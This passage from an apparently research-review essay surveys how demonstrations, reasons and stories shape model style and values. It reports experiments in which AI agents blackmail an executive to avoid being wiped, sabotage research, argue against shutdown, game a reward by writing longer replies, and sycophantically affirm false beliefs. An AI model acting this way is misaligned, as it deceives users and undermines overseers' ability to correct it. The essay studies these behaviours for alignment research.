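DITTO finished about 24 points ahead of few-shot prompting, which puts the demonstrations in the prompt. It was about 28 ahead of prompts that users wrote and revised themselves, and 12 ahead of fine-tuning. The first two leads are large, especially as GPT-4 was a much stronger model than Mistral 7B. The lead over fine-tuning is less certain, because each method was in only 128 comparisons, judged by just 16 people.

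Users' own prompts scored nearly as well as putting the four demonstrations in GPT-4's prompt, so their low score doesn't prove that people can't describe their style. DITTO's advantage came from how it used the demonstrations.

Some of those demonstrations may not have been entirely in the user's own style, because participants changed slightly less than half of GPT-4's draft on average. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026), 81 people edited language models' drafts for tasks where personal style mattered to them. The edited texts were still closer in style to the models' writing than to the participants' own unaided writing, although participants often felt that the texts represented them. A developer who wants a person's real style should probably ask for emails they wrote before they had an assistant.

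Demonstrations were also far more efficient than comparisons in a small trial. One researcher wrote four demonstrations and judged 500 pairs of emails from the original Mistral model. Training on the 500 judgments did not bring the model any closer to DITTO's performance with the four demonstrations. If neither email in a pair sounds like you, choosing the less bad one gives little information about how you write. Even when the pairs came from a model already fine-tuned on the demonstrations, 500 judgments weren't enough to match DITTO.

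Most of the benefit came from the first few demonstrations. In the tests on students' writing, three demonstrations improved the win rate by about 12% relative to one, and seven improved it by about 15%.

### Better models, better prompts

Stronger models have made the training less necessary. Cho, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning*, changed only the prompt. Their method, TICL, starts with seven of the user's texts. The model attempts the task that one of these texts was written for, compares its draft with the user's version and explains how the styles differ. TICL adds the failed draft and the explanation to the prompt, then repeats the process.

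TICL beat DITTO in 76.6% of comparisons, averaged over two models and two collections of texts. Explanations accounted for up to 77% of TICL's improvement over examples alone. But much of its advantage over DITTO came from using better models. Claude 3 Sonnet with only the seven texts in its prompt beat DITTO's Mistral model 74% of the time on students' writing and 86.5% of the time on news articles. GPT-4o judged the comparisons, and the researchers tested only the authors whose style it recognized most reliably.

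Less distinctive or less formal writers may be harder to imitate. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave six models five texts to imitate from each of about 400 ordinary authors. Programs that check whether two texts have the same author accepted about 96% of the imitated emails, but they also accepted 85% of emails the models wrote without any examples. They accepted 50% to 66% of imitated forum posts and only 17% to 21% of imitated blog posts. Giving the models ten examples instead of two made little difference. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may well do better.

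### Working backward from behavior to a score

DITTO's score is implicit in the model's probabilities, so nobody can read from it what the model learned about the user's style. Shaikh and colleagues ask whether the model's values shift as well, "or is it just style?"

Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer supplies a scoring rule and the model learns behavior that scores highly. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and infers a scoring rule that rates it highly.

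The demonstrations alone don't determine the scoring rule. A rule that gives every email ten out of ten rates the demonstrations as highly as possible but is useless. Methods therefore often search for a rule that scores the demonstrations above the model's own attempts. Several rules may still fit, just as several lessons can fit the same examples.

Once the model has a way to score replies, it can learn from its own complete replies instead of only predicting the next word of someone else's. In principle, it can even outdo the people it learned from, because several clumsy attempts at a goal may reveal the goal well enough that a better attempt, one nobody demonstrated, would score higher.

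### A score with eight ingredients

Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used a score that people can inspect. Their method, PARED, reduces each reply to eight numbers:

- Another model rates its helpfulness and its harmlessness from 1 to 10.
- A program estimates how much of its vocabulary belongs to each of five topics.
- The last number is its length in tokens.

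A simple classifier learns to tell the demonstrations from the model's replies using these numbers, their squares and the product of each pair. If *φ*(*x*, *y*) is the list of eight numbers and *D* is the classifier's estimate of the chance that the reply is a demonstration, the reward is

*r*(*x*, *y*) = log *D*(*φ*(*x*, *y*)).

A reply gets a reward of −0.11 if the classifier gives it a 90% chance of being a demonstration, and −2.30 if the classifier gives it a 10% chance. The researchers train the model to get higher rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started. As the model's replies change, the researchers keep refitting the classifier to tell the new replies from the demonstrations.

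This resembles extracting a rubric from comparisons, except that the researchers choose the criteria and the demonstrations determine only how much each one counts.

PARED's main test covered writing for an audience, not in one person's style. The same model had to answer a message one way for an adult and another way for a child. The table shows how often the trained versions of Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, beat the original according to a model judge, excluding ties.

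| Training | 500 demonstrations | 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 57.9% | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 64.6% | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 65.5% | 85.8% |

With 500 demonstrations, PARED did better than fine-tuning, whether or not the model had been fine-tuned first. With 4,000, it helped only when applied after fine-tuning. In one conversation, a child asked how to use a pipe as a weapon and then how to use an animal as one. The original model objected to using animals but listed ways to fight with a pipe. The fine-tuned version declined and suggested talking to a trusted adult, and the version with PARED also suggested exercise, writing things down and learning self-defense.

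The case for inferring a score is weaker than these figures suggest. With the 4,000 demonstrations, DPO after fine-tuning reached 82.0%, and its difference from PARED's 85.8% could be due to chance. The researchers also tried rewarding the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness ratings, with no classifier. Without fine-tuning first, this did as well as PARED. After fine-tuning, it did much worse on Qwen, at 73.8%, but better on another small model, Gemma 3-4B, where it reached 75.9% against PARED's 61.8%.

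It is also unclear whether PARED won by imitating the demonstrations more closely. In the reported runs that began with a fine-tuned model, the eight numbers for its replies ended up further from the numbers for the demonstrations.

Despite the paper's title, GPT-5.1 rather than a human wrote the demonstrations, using one set of instructions for adults and another for children. A model following fixed instructions is likely to write more consistently than a group of people, so the demonstrations may have been easier to classify than human writing. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Even 500 demonstrations are far more than one person would write to train an email assistant.

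### When longer looks more expert

Because PARED's score is explicit, the researchers could see why one version failed. In that version, they fitted the classifier once, before this stage of training, and did not update it. It had learned that longer replies were more likely to be demonstrations, which was a reasonable clue at the time. The model then raised its score by writing longer replies. Its average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged only 532.

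By the end, the classifier rated the demonstration as more expert than the model's reply in only about 8% of pairs. The model's win rate against the original was 58.1%, well below the 79.0% it had reached with fine-tuning alone.

Refitting the classifier fixed the problem. Once the model wrote very long replies, length was no longer a sign that a reply was a demonstration, so length was no longer rewarded. Replies stayed at around 648 tokens, and the win rate was 85.8%.

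Removing length from the score worked almost as well. With the other seven numbers, a fine-tuned model reached 83.7% even when the classifier stayed fixed. For a model without fine-tuning, removing length worked better, raising PARED's win rate from 72.1% to 84.6% with refitting. Choosing what goes into the score can therefore matter more than using a more sophisticated training method.

Somebody could remove length because it was one of eight listed measures, but the list also limits what PARED can learn. None of the measures tracks whether a writer jokes with friends or opens with an apology, unless the model rating helpfulness happens to respond to it. DITTO isn't limited to a list, so it can learn habits that nobody thought to name, but it can also learn a shortcut without anyone noticing.

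### Does later training only change the format?

If four emails can change how a model writes, perhaps it could already write that way and only had to learn to choose that style. LIMA (Zhou et al., 2023) made a much broader claim of this kind after turning a language model into a capable assistant by fine-tuning it on just 1,000 examples. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learned almost entirely during pre-training," the first training on a very large amount of text, and that later training mainly teaches the model which format to use with people.

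Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tested how much a shallow change to a model can achieve. They trained the base version of Meta's Llama 2 to imitate the finished chat version, changing only the base model's output layer, the last step, which turns the model's internal state into probabilities for the next word.

The adjustment reproduced all of the chat version's improvement in avoiding harmful and toxic answers. It reproduced an average of 78% of the improvement in truthfulness but only 58% of the improvement in math. On a problem about a bakery, the adjusted model set out its work neatly, much as the chat version did, but added $204, $160 and $330 to get $894. The chat version correctly got $694.

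So later training changes more than the format, at least for math. The safety result is also narrower than it looks, because the test included no harmless requests and so could not show whether a model refuses too much.

More recent work also finds deeper changes. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that later training altered early layers of the models it studied and changed how they used information about a text when answering a question. The models' judgments sometimes got worse.

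### Measuring the missing instructions

Part of the dispute comes from the vagueness of words like "knowledge" and "superficial." Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replace them with a length. They ask how short a program could be if it had access to a model and had to reach a certain score on a task:

*C*(*T*_δ | *θ*) = min {length(*P*) : score(*P* with *θ*) ≥ *δ*}.

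Here *T* is the task, *δ* the required score, *θ* the model and *P* the program. The program might contain a prompt, some training examples or changes to the model's weights (its adjustable numbers). The hypothesis is that, with access to a pretrained model, very short programs are enough for many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) was enough for one model, Olmo3-32B, to reach 72.2% on a test of school math. Without such a program, none of the pretrained models got above 29.6%. A program about the size of one photograph raised the score only to 78.4%, and even the longest programs barely improved on that. A short program can therefore make most of an ability available, but closing the remaining gap can require a much longer one.

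These program lengths are upper limits, because there is no general way to prove that a program is the shortest possible. The experiments covered math, translation and following instructions, which can all be scored automatically. There is no agreed way to score a comforting email, so nobody can calculate how long a program for writing one would have to be.

### Selecting an ability or adding one

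In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) suggest asking whether training only makes a model more likely to give replies it could already produce in a realistic number of attempts, or brings new replies within reach. They put much of style and format training in the first category.

A dramatic change can still belong to that group. When training rewards replies but keeps the model close to its starting point, the odds of one kind of reply over another change by a factor of

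e^(Δ*R* / *β*),

where Δ*R* is the difference in reward and *β* is the strength of the pull back toward the starting point. Suppose a model writes the way a user likes once in 1,000 attempts, and that Δ*R* is 1 and *β* is 0.1. The odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, so about 96% of its replies are now in that style. Anyone who saw only one reply before and one after might think it had learned something new. If the model had never written that way in any number of attempts, there would have been nothing to multiply.

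*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes counting the bits of useful information that a model absorbs from its examples. For each example, the method takes the number of bits the model needs to predict it on first sight and subtracts the number the trained model needs for a new one, then adds up the differences. If the model needs 300, 220, 200 and 200 bits for four emails, and then 200 for a new email, it has absorbed 120 bits. Teaching a new ability should generally take more bits than bringing out an existing one, though a single example can sometimes teach the model a lot. So far this is a theory with simple worked cases, and it hasn't settled whether example emails teach a new ability or bring out an existing one.

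The evidence on personal style better fits the idea that examples select a way of writing the model is already capable of. Claude 3 Sonnet imitated authors well from seven texts in its prompt. Since a prompt doesn't change a model's weights, it must already have been able to write in roughly those ways. DITTO's gains also leveled off after a few demonstrations. When models wrote unconvincing blog posts, giving them ten examples instead of two didn't make the posts convincing.

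Training a model on a few examples can also make its existing abilities harder to elicit. Shaikh and colleagues found that models they had trained on someone's writing sometimes refused to write code.

Li and Liu point out that fine-tuning can add an ability if the demonstrations contain enough of what the model lacks. But four emails can't contain much of that. Before fine-tuning, a developer could sample a few hundred replies from the model. If none are good, a handful of demonstrations probably won't be enough.

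### An email the demonstrations don't cover

The researcher who promised lab mates some "EYE SCREAM" also provided two example emails telling students there would be no seminar, which were short, friendly and free of jokes. Even one person's style therefore includes some judgment about the audience, and a model could learn from the four emails to joke with colleagues and write plainly to students.

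Suppose the same person has to tell the lab that a colleague's mother has died. Joking with colleagues would now be wrong, although it fits every demonstration. The 16-person study was unlikely to include such a case, because GPT-4 suggested many of the tasks and was told to propose ones that called for the same style and values. That was reasonable for most emails, since the goal was to sound like the user, but it makes DITTO's success weak evidence that a few examples can teach tact.

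DITTO also assumes that the demonstration is always better than the model's attempt. That is reasonable when the goal is to sound like the person who wrote it, but a person's attempt at comfort may be worse than the model's. In Lend an Ear, a participant responded to a woman whose mother had cancer with a story about their own mother. If a model had asked the woman how she was coping, DITTO would still have trained it to prefer the participant's story.

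## Demonstrations with and without the reasons for them

An email inviting lab mates out for ice cream doesn't include the writer's reason for joking with them but writing plainly to students. A developer could add the reason, but the extra work is justified only if models learn more from demonstrations that include one. The strongest evidence that they do comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which is about serious misconduct rather than tact.

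### A goal and an unethical way to reach it

Each test gives a model a goal in a fictional workplace and an unethical way to reach it. In one, an AI agent reads company emails and learns that the company is about to wipe it and that Kyle, the man in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. The agent can blackmail him or let the wipe go ahead. In other tests it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, misbehaved in 22% of runs on average.

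Kutasov and colleagues blame a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools. They think the model fell back on what it had read about AIs, including science fiction, when it was put in an unfamiliar role. Sonnet 4 did misbehave more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

To teach Sonnet 4 the right conduct by example, the researchers had Claude respond to scenarios much like the tests, kept about 10,000 transcripts in which it didn't take the unethical option, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. This reduced the rate of misconduct only to 15%.

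The researchers then gave Claude extra instructions while it wrote its responses. In the best version, they told it to admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and object openly to unjust rules while leaving final decisions to humans. They deleted these instructions before training Sonnet 4 on the responses, which discussed the ethics of the choice more often. This time misconduct fell to about 3%.

In a much smaller set of examples, the user has the dilemma and Claude only gives advice.

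| Training examples | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Claude faces a dilemma and acts correctly | About 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as training on a set 28 times its size, even though the advice looked much less like the tests. It also led to better results on a broader automated assessment of misconduct than either the 30-million-token or the 85-million-token set. Anthropic had trained an earlier product, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the look-alike scenarios. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. Training on scenarios so close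 to the test can therefore improve the test results, and so hide the misbehavior, without fixing it.

### Six steps to a piece of advice

In one of the advice examples, a security architect for a power grid asks how much the grid's automated defenses should be allowed to do without human approval. The current limit is 10% of network capacity, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. But attacks now move faster than the staff can approve countermeasures. Claude declines to name a new limit, explaining that it doesn't know the grid and that other people should take part in the decision. It suggests finding out what went wrong in the earlier outage, automating only the steps that are easy to reverse, and speeding up the approvals.

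Claude wrote both sides of such conversations, guided by its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the values and behavior it wants from Claude:

1. Divide the constitution into sections.
2. For each section, invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem and the stakes are fairly high.
3. Draft the user's message.
4. Review the draft and improve it, for example by making it sound more like something a person would type.
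5. Write a reply, with temporary instructions to follow the constitution.
6. Reread the whole conversation alongside the relevant section, and rewrite the reply to fit that section as closely as possible.

Skipping the fourth step raised misconduct to 2%, an increase within the margin of error. Skipping the sixth raised it to 19%, nearly as high as with no advice training. The unrevised replies were also advice about dilemmas, and Claude had written them with the constitution in mind, but training Sonnet 4 on them barely reduced its misconduct.

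### Was it the reasons?

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the reasons matter more than the actions. The reasons were explanations in the visible response, because the researchers had turned off the model's private thinking.

The comparison is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because the plain examples were the model's ordinary responses. Sonnet 4 already behaved well in 78% of test runs, so many of the examples probably showed it what it would have done anyway. An expert's demonstration of something the model can't yet do might teach it much more, even without an explanation.

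The plain examples also contained some reasons. In one, an AI that assesses damage to fishing boats refuses to sabotage a rival system because that would compromise its integrity. In a published example with more reasoning, an AI declines to falsify performance data and also plans to say openly that the comparison is unfair and to raise the matter through proper channels. The second AI behaves better as well as explaining itself more fully. The final rewrite of the advice could likewise have improved Claude's recommendations as well as the reasons for them.

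A cleaner test holds the action fixed and changes only the explanation. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, did this with the trivial habit of putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, on math solutions with boxed answers. When they then asked it about other things, such as gift ideas, it boxed only 10.3% of its answers. When every training solution began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer, the figure rose to 94.5%. It was just as high when the training skipped the boxed answers themselves, so the model didn't need direct practice in writing them.

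But when the researchers replaced that sentence with "This is one question from a larger set of problems," the model still boxed 62.5% of its answers, which they can't explain. Other irrelevant sentences produced figures as low as 21.5%, so sentences that had nothing to do with boxes accounted for between 13% and 62% of the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues had no such control. The sentence about boxes is also a weak example of a reason, because it gives a policy but not why anyone would want it.

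In a second experiment, de la Fuente and Conmy trained models on advice about topics such as food and pest control. Some replies cited animal suffering as the reason for their recommendations, while others made the same recommendations for ordinary practical reasons. For example, a reply could recommend blocking a mouse hole instead of laying glue traps because the traps would make the mouse suffer, or because blocking the hole works best in a kitchen. Models trained on the first kind of reply showed more concern for animals in new conversations. However, a model judge scored how much concern each reply expressed, so models trained to express concern had an advantage whether or not their recommendations had changed.

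Reasons can also strengthen undesirable behavior. In a third experiment, the researchers deliberately trained models to argue against being shut down. The model whose examples gave the most explicit reasons for staying in operation argued hardest in new situations. In one, it played a university help desk during a change of systems. The user asked for a short incident note with no pitch, but the model kept recommending that the university leave it running.

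It also matters who writes the reasons. When GPT-4.1 wrote them for these two experiments, the small model that learned from them did worse on a test of difficult science questions. When the small model rewrote the reasons itself, it kept more of its ability but learned the intended behavior less strongly.

### Stories that show someone deciding

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The models learned from the stories as ordinary text, before any training in conversation. Fourteen million tokens of these stories substantially reduced misconduct in the tests, although the researchers hadn't designed the stories to address blackmail or sabotage.

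A later set of about 12,000 stories gave more attention to a character's state of mind. Many were about ordinary difficult conversations, in which an AI sets a boundary, copes with its own self-criticism or stays calm under pressure. The narrator describes what the AI notices and considers before it speaks. Adding these stories to documents about the constitution cut misconduct by a further factor of between 1.3 and 3. With a large collection of both, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. (The starting point is higher than 22% because it covers only blackmail, in a model with less safety training.)

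The stories put reasons into words, but they are still a way of showing rather than telling, because they follow a character reasoning about one situation and don't have to state a rule for others. Suppose a story features the user whose dog died on the morning of a presentation. The AI begins a list of coping tips, notices that the talk is only a few hours away, and deletes the list. It wonders whether to suggest postponing, realizes it doesn't know if that is possible, and asks. The user sees only three short sentences, but a model trained on the story also gets the discarded list and the fact that made the AI discard it. The story shows the AI seeing which fact matters, an ability that McDowell's kind person has and that an ordinary demonstration leaves out.

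Kutasov and colleagues don't know which feature of the stories helped. They suspect the psychological skills mattered, but say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked as well. They could test this by removing the inner monologue from the same stories and training another model on the result.

### Rules that a model reads about but never sees in use

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that very few demonstrations will be enough, even when descriptions and stories work this well. The researchers invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Under a set of rules called the Charter, it should choose among qualified crews partly by who has had the least work that year. It could instead choose the cheapest crew.

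The researchers trained models on documents about AIs that follow the Charter, and then on 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew the Charter favored was also the cheapest. When the Charter and the lowest price later conflicted, the largest model followed the Charter 90% of the time. Since the demonstrations were consistent with either rule, the model's preference for the Charter came from the documents. The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases in which the AI chose a cheaper crew against the Charter. After this change, the model followed the Charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it still described the rules correctly and endorsed them about as often as before.

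The other 98% of the demonstrations fit both lessons, so only these 164 showed which one was right. A developer who explains at length how to comfort someone well could run into the same problem if most of the example conversations are easy and the few difficult ones contain bad replies.

In another experiment, Baines and colleagues demonstrated five clauses of the Charter and covered two others only in documents. The largest model applied those two clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without documents about the Charter. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. Both gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two clauses with more description, so the gains had come partly from examples.

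The Charter is a list of arbitrary rules, so this tests describing rules more than explaining them. Almost all the testing also took place in one artificial setting, and the researchers expect that AI companies have better methods. But they also cite research at OpenAI in which the effects of such documents tended to disappear after further training in reasoning, with no clear benefit on realistic tests. In Anthropic's experiments, the benefit survived further training, but that training aimed to make the model harmless.

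Other researchers had trained versions of a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to behave better in tests like Anthropic's. De la Fuente and Conmy then trained these versions further on harmless, unrelated examples. A version that had learned only from demonstrations lost up to 88% of its improvement, while one that had first been trained on documents about the intended values lost up to 39%. Each figure comes from a single training run. Documents may therefore make good conduct last longer, even if they can't replace the demonstrations.

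### Reasons that would spoil the reply

Nearly everyone can explain what is wrong with blackmail, but a mediator who stays out of an argument about dishes may be able to say only that it didn't seem serious yet. If a developer presses for more, the mediator may give a reason that had nothing to do with the decision, as experts sometimes do when they explain their work. The boxing experiment suggests that a model can generalize far more widely from a stated policy than from examples alone. That helps when the policy is right, but a wrong one, such as "I stay silent until someone uses an insult", could do more damage than an example of silence with no explanation.

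Claude wrote the reasons for Kutasov and colleagues, so they didn't have to ask experts. The crucial sixth step was to compare each reply with a section of the constitution. To do the same for comforting, a developer needs a text that already describes good comfort well. The 27 skills that Claude extracted from supportive conversations were an attempt at such a text, but the first version made a model worse.

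Another difficulty is that the explanations in Anthropic's examples are part of the reply. The grid architect benefits from hearing why Claude won't name a number, but a grieving user wouldn't want to read, "I'm asking a question instead of offering advice because you haven't told me what hurts most." Explaining a tactful choice to the person it was meant to help can make it less tactful. The reasons that helped models recognize harmful requests could also sound like accusations when included in a refusal.

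The reasons don't have to appear in the reply. OpenAI's training for safe completions taught a model to reproduce both its replies and the reasoning behind them, and in a story the narrator can give the reasoning. Researchers could try either approach on comfort or mediation and compare the result with a model trained on the same replies without the reasoning. The experiments on Claude measured blackmail and sabotage, so researchers can't use them to predict the result.

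Anthropic also ran those experiments on its own models, with tests and a constitution it wrote. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work and that other companies might get different results. They recommend combining demonstrations with the principles behind them, which is a weaker claim than saying the principles alone are enough.

### What developers now write down

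Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) generally favors good judgment over strict rules and tries to explain the rules it does contain. In one of its examples, Claude learns always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional, even when that doesn't serve the person. Claude might then conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping, so the narrow rule could also affect conversations unrelated to emotions.

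OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* introduced an earlier version, with one section that set a warm, empathetic and helpful default style and another on formatting. On October 29, 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values: being faithful to what people intend, minimizing harm, being honest and open, helping people make their own choices, and acting with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

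Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec removes most of the detailed style guidance and lets style adapt to what people prefer. OpenAI says that its models don't yet fully reflect the document and that it is exploring new ways to teach them the values. It hasn't published the results, so it isn't yet known whether a model that has learned "care" will respond well to someone whose dog has died.

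In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI removed kindness, curiosity and an instruction to "love humanity" from the spec along with the style guidance. He argues that these were never matters of style. He also sees a widening contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character, since OpenAI's values are still principles for action. Style and judgment are hard to separate in a conversation with a grieving person, where a kind reply and a correct one can differ by a few words.

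*Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is little independent guidance on how to write such documents. Mowshowitz's main criticism of OpenAI's document would be a good place to start. He thinks that several principles would support the same answer in many of its new examples, so the examples don't show a model what to do when the principles conflict. In the Charter experiment, 98% of the demonstrations had the same weakness.

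## Training a model to sound warm

Kindness involves more than style, so changing only the tone of an assistant's training replies may not make it kinder. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tried this with five models in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. All five sounded warmer afterward, but their answers became less accurate.

### The same facts in friendlier words

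For their 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher took 1,617 conversations that people had shared from ChatGPT. They chose equal numbers of six kinds, including factual questions, requests for advice and refusals. GPT-4o then rewrote all 3,667 of the assistant's replies. Its instructions, which the preprint includes, were to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend," validating feelings, offering reassurance and saying "we," while keeping every fact and adding little length. The researchers compared 50 of the new replies with the originals to check that GPT-4o had followed the instructions.

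They fine-tuned Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o, all released in 2024, on the rewritten replies. Before and after this training, each model answered questions from four standard tests in its own words. The average error rate rose by:

- 8.6 percentage points on medical questions
- 8.4 points on questions that invite common misconceptions
- 5.4 points on conspiracy theories and other disinformation
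- 4.9 points on trivia

The original models' error rates had ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the task. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Ibrahim and colleagues put the average rise at 7.4 points. (The abstract mentions 10 to 30 points, which is more than the average for any of the four tests.)

The warm GPT-4o named World War II as the deadliest war without American involvement, then wrote in the next sentence that the United States had played a significant role in it. When asked whether Hitler died in Berlin or escaped to Argentina, the warm Mistral-Small invited the user to explore this "intriguing piece of history together" and made a case that he escaped.

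### Users who are sad or mistaken

In AI research, sycophancy usually means affirming a user's beliefs whether or not they are true. Applied to a person, the word implies flattery with a motive, but here it describes only what the model writes. To measure it, Ibrahim and colleagues added a wrong answer to the same questions, such as "I think the answer is London" for the capital of France. They also tried adding remarks that expressed an emotion, a relationship with the model or how much the answer mattered.

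When the user sounded sad, the gap between the warm and original models grew from 7.4 to 11.9 points. Anger and happiness made no clear difference, and the gap shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion.

The preprint's figures for individual models are less uniform. This table shows how many percentage points warmth training added to each model's error rate.

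| Model | Plain question | Sad user | False belief | Sad user with a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8b | 0 | 13 | 5 | 15 |
| Llama-70b | 5 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| Mistral-Small | 15 | 9 | 13 | 14 |
| Qwen-32b | 10 | 21 | 13 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 2 | 7 | 7 |

When users stated no false belief, expressing sadness greatly widened the gap in errors between the warm and original versions of three models, but narrowed it for Mistral-Small and GPT-4o. When users did state a false belief, warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. They already made about 7 points more when users stated no belief, so most of the gap reflects lower accuracy in general, and a greater tendency to agree accounts for only about 3 or 4 points.

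### How a lesson about tone becomes a lesson about agreeing

Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate sycophancy with a user who says they're feeling down about everything and think the Earth is flat. The original model politely responds that the Earth is a sphere. The warm model responds with sympathy, then adds, "You're right, the Earth is flat!"

The rewritten replies were supposed to keep every fact, so they shouldn't have taught the model anything about the shape of the Earth. But suppose many of them go to users who are stuck on some code, and begin "I totally get how frustrating this is" before giving the solution. These replies fit both "be kind about the user's situation" and "take the user's side," which lead to different replies only when the user is wrong.

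The opening may also affect what follows, because each word a model generates depends on the words before it. After a sentence telling the user that their feelings make complete sense, "you're right" may be more likely than "that isn't true." In the refusal experiments, even opening with "Thank you for asking!" led to more refusals. Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it wouldn't account for the mistake about World War II.

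### Is warmth to blame, or fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of how its replies sound. To check for this, Ibrahim and colleagues gave the models standard tests of general knowledge and math. The warm versions did about as well as the originals, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on general knowledge. The warm models' replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average rise in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

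The most informative control used the same conversations with replies rewritten to be cold (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). After this training, the changes in error rate for Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. According to the preprint, the cold replies were the warm ones with the warmth removed. If so, any fact GPT-4o lost while adding warmth should be missing from both sets, so lost facts can't explain why only the warm models got worse.

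Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the experiment had no version trained on the original replies. They added one, using 15,870 conversations from the same source and three small models. Training on the unaltered replies lowered accuracy on the misconceptions test by 9 points for both Llama and Qwen. Training on warm replies lowered it by 9 points for Llama and 6 for Qwen, so warmth did no additional harm on that test. Shi and colleagues mainly blame the declines on the mismatch between long chats and short test questions.

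Their control was worth adding, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. They trained only small models, on nearly ten times as many conversations as the earlier study, in which only the smallest model lost general knowledge. Some of their tests were multiple choice, so a model couldn't soften an answer until it became wrong. Their sycophancy test was unlikely to detect an increase, because the models sided with the user about 95% of the time before any training. Fine-tuning probably does harm small models in general, but that doesn't explain why cold training didn't harm the larger ones.

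### What the models already associated with warmth

Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the problem starts with human writing. People who want to comfort someone often soften the truth or avoid contradicting them, so a model that learned from their writing may already associate warmth with agreement. Training it to be warmer would then strengthen both. Instructing models to be warm, with no training, also tended to make them less accurate, which is some evidence for this explanation. But the effect was weaker and less consistent than with training, and in the preprint Llama-70b answered plain questions better with these instructions.

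Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, found that warmth and sycophancy were linked in Llama 2 7B, an old, small model. When they adjusted the model's internal activity to make it less sycophantic, its sycophancy score fell from 85 to 46, and its warmth score fell too, from 61.5 to 26.5. They then developed a way to adjust the two traits more independently, but when they tried to raise warmth and lower sycophancy together, warmth only reached 43, with sycophancy at 51.5.

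The link could also come from later training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) estimates how sycophantic training data is by comparing it with a model's internal pattern for sycophancy. Example replies for supervised fine-tuning scored about as high as data for preference training, so developers can't assume that example replies are free of sycophancy just because nobody chose them by popularity.

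Another explanation is that the rewritten replies rarely corrected users warmly. The researchers made sure to include refusals, but they had no category for replies that tell users they are mistaken. The results fit this explanation, because the warm models were trained on plenty of kind refusals and still refused harmful requests about as often as the originals did.

But the cold replies came from the same conversations, so they contained just as few corrections, and the cold models didn't become less accurate. So a lack of corrections isn't enough to cause the problem. The most likely explanation combines the last two: the models already associated warmth with agreement, and the new examples did nothing to separate them. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with warm corrections added to the training set.

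### Training for warmth and candor together

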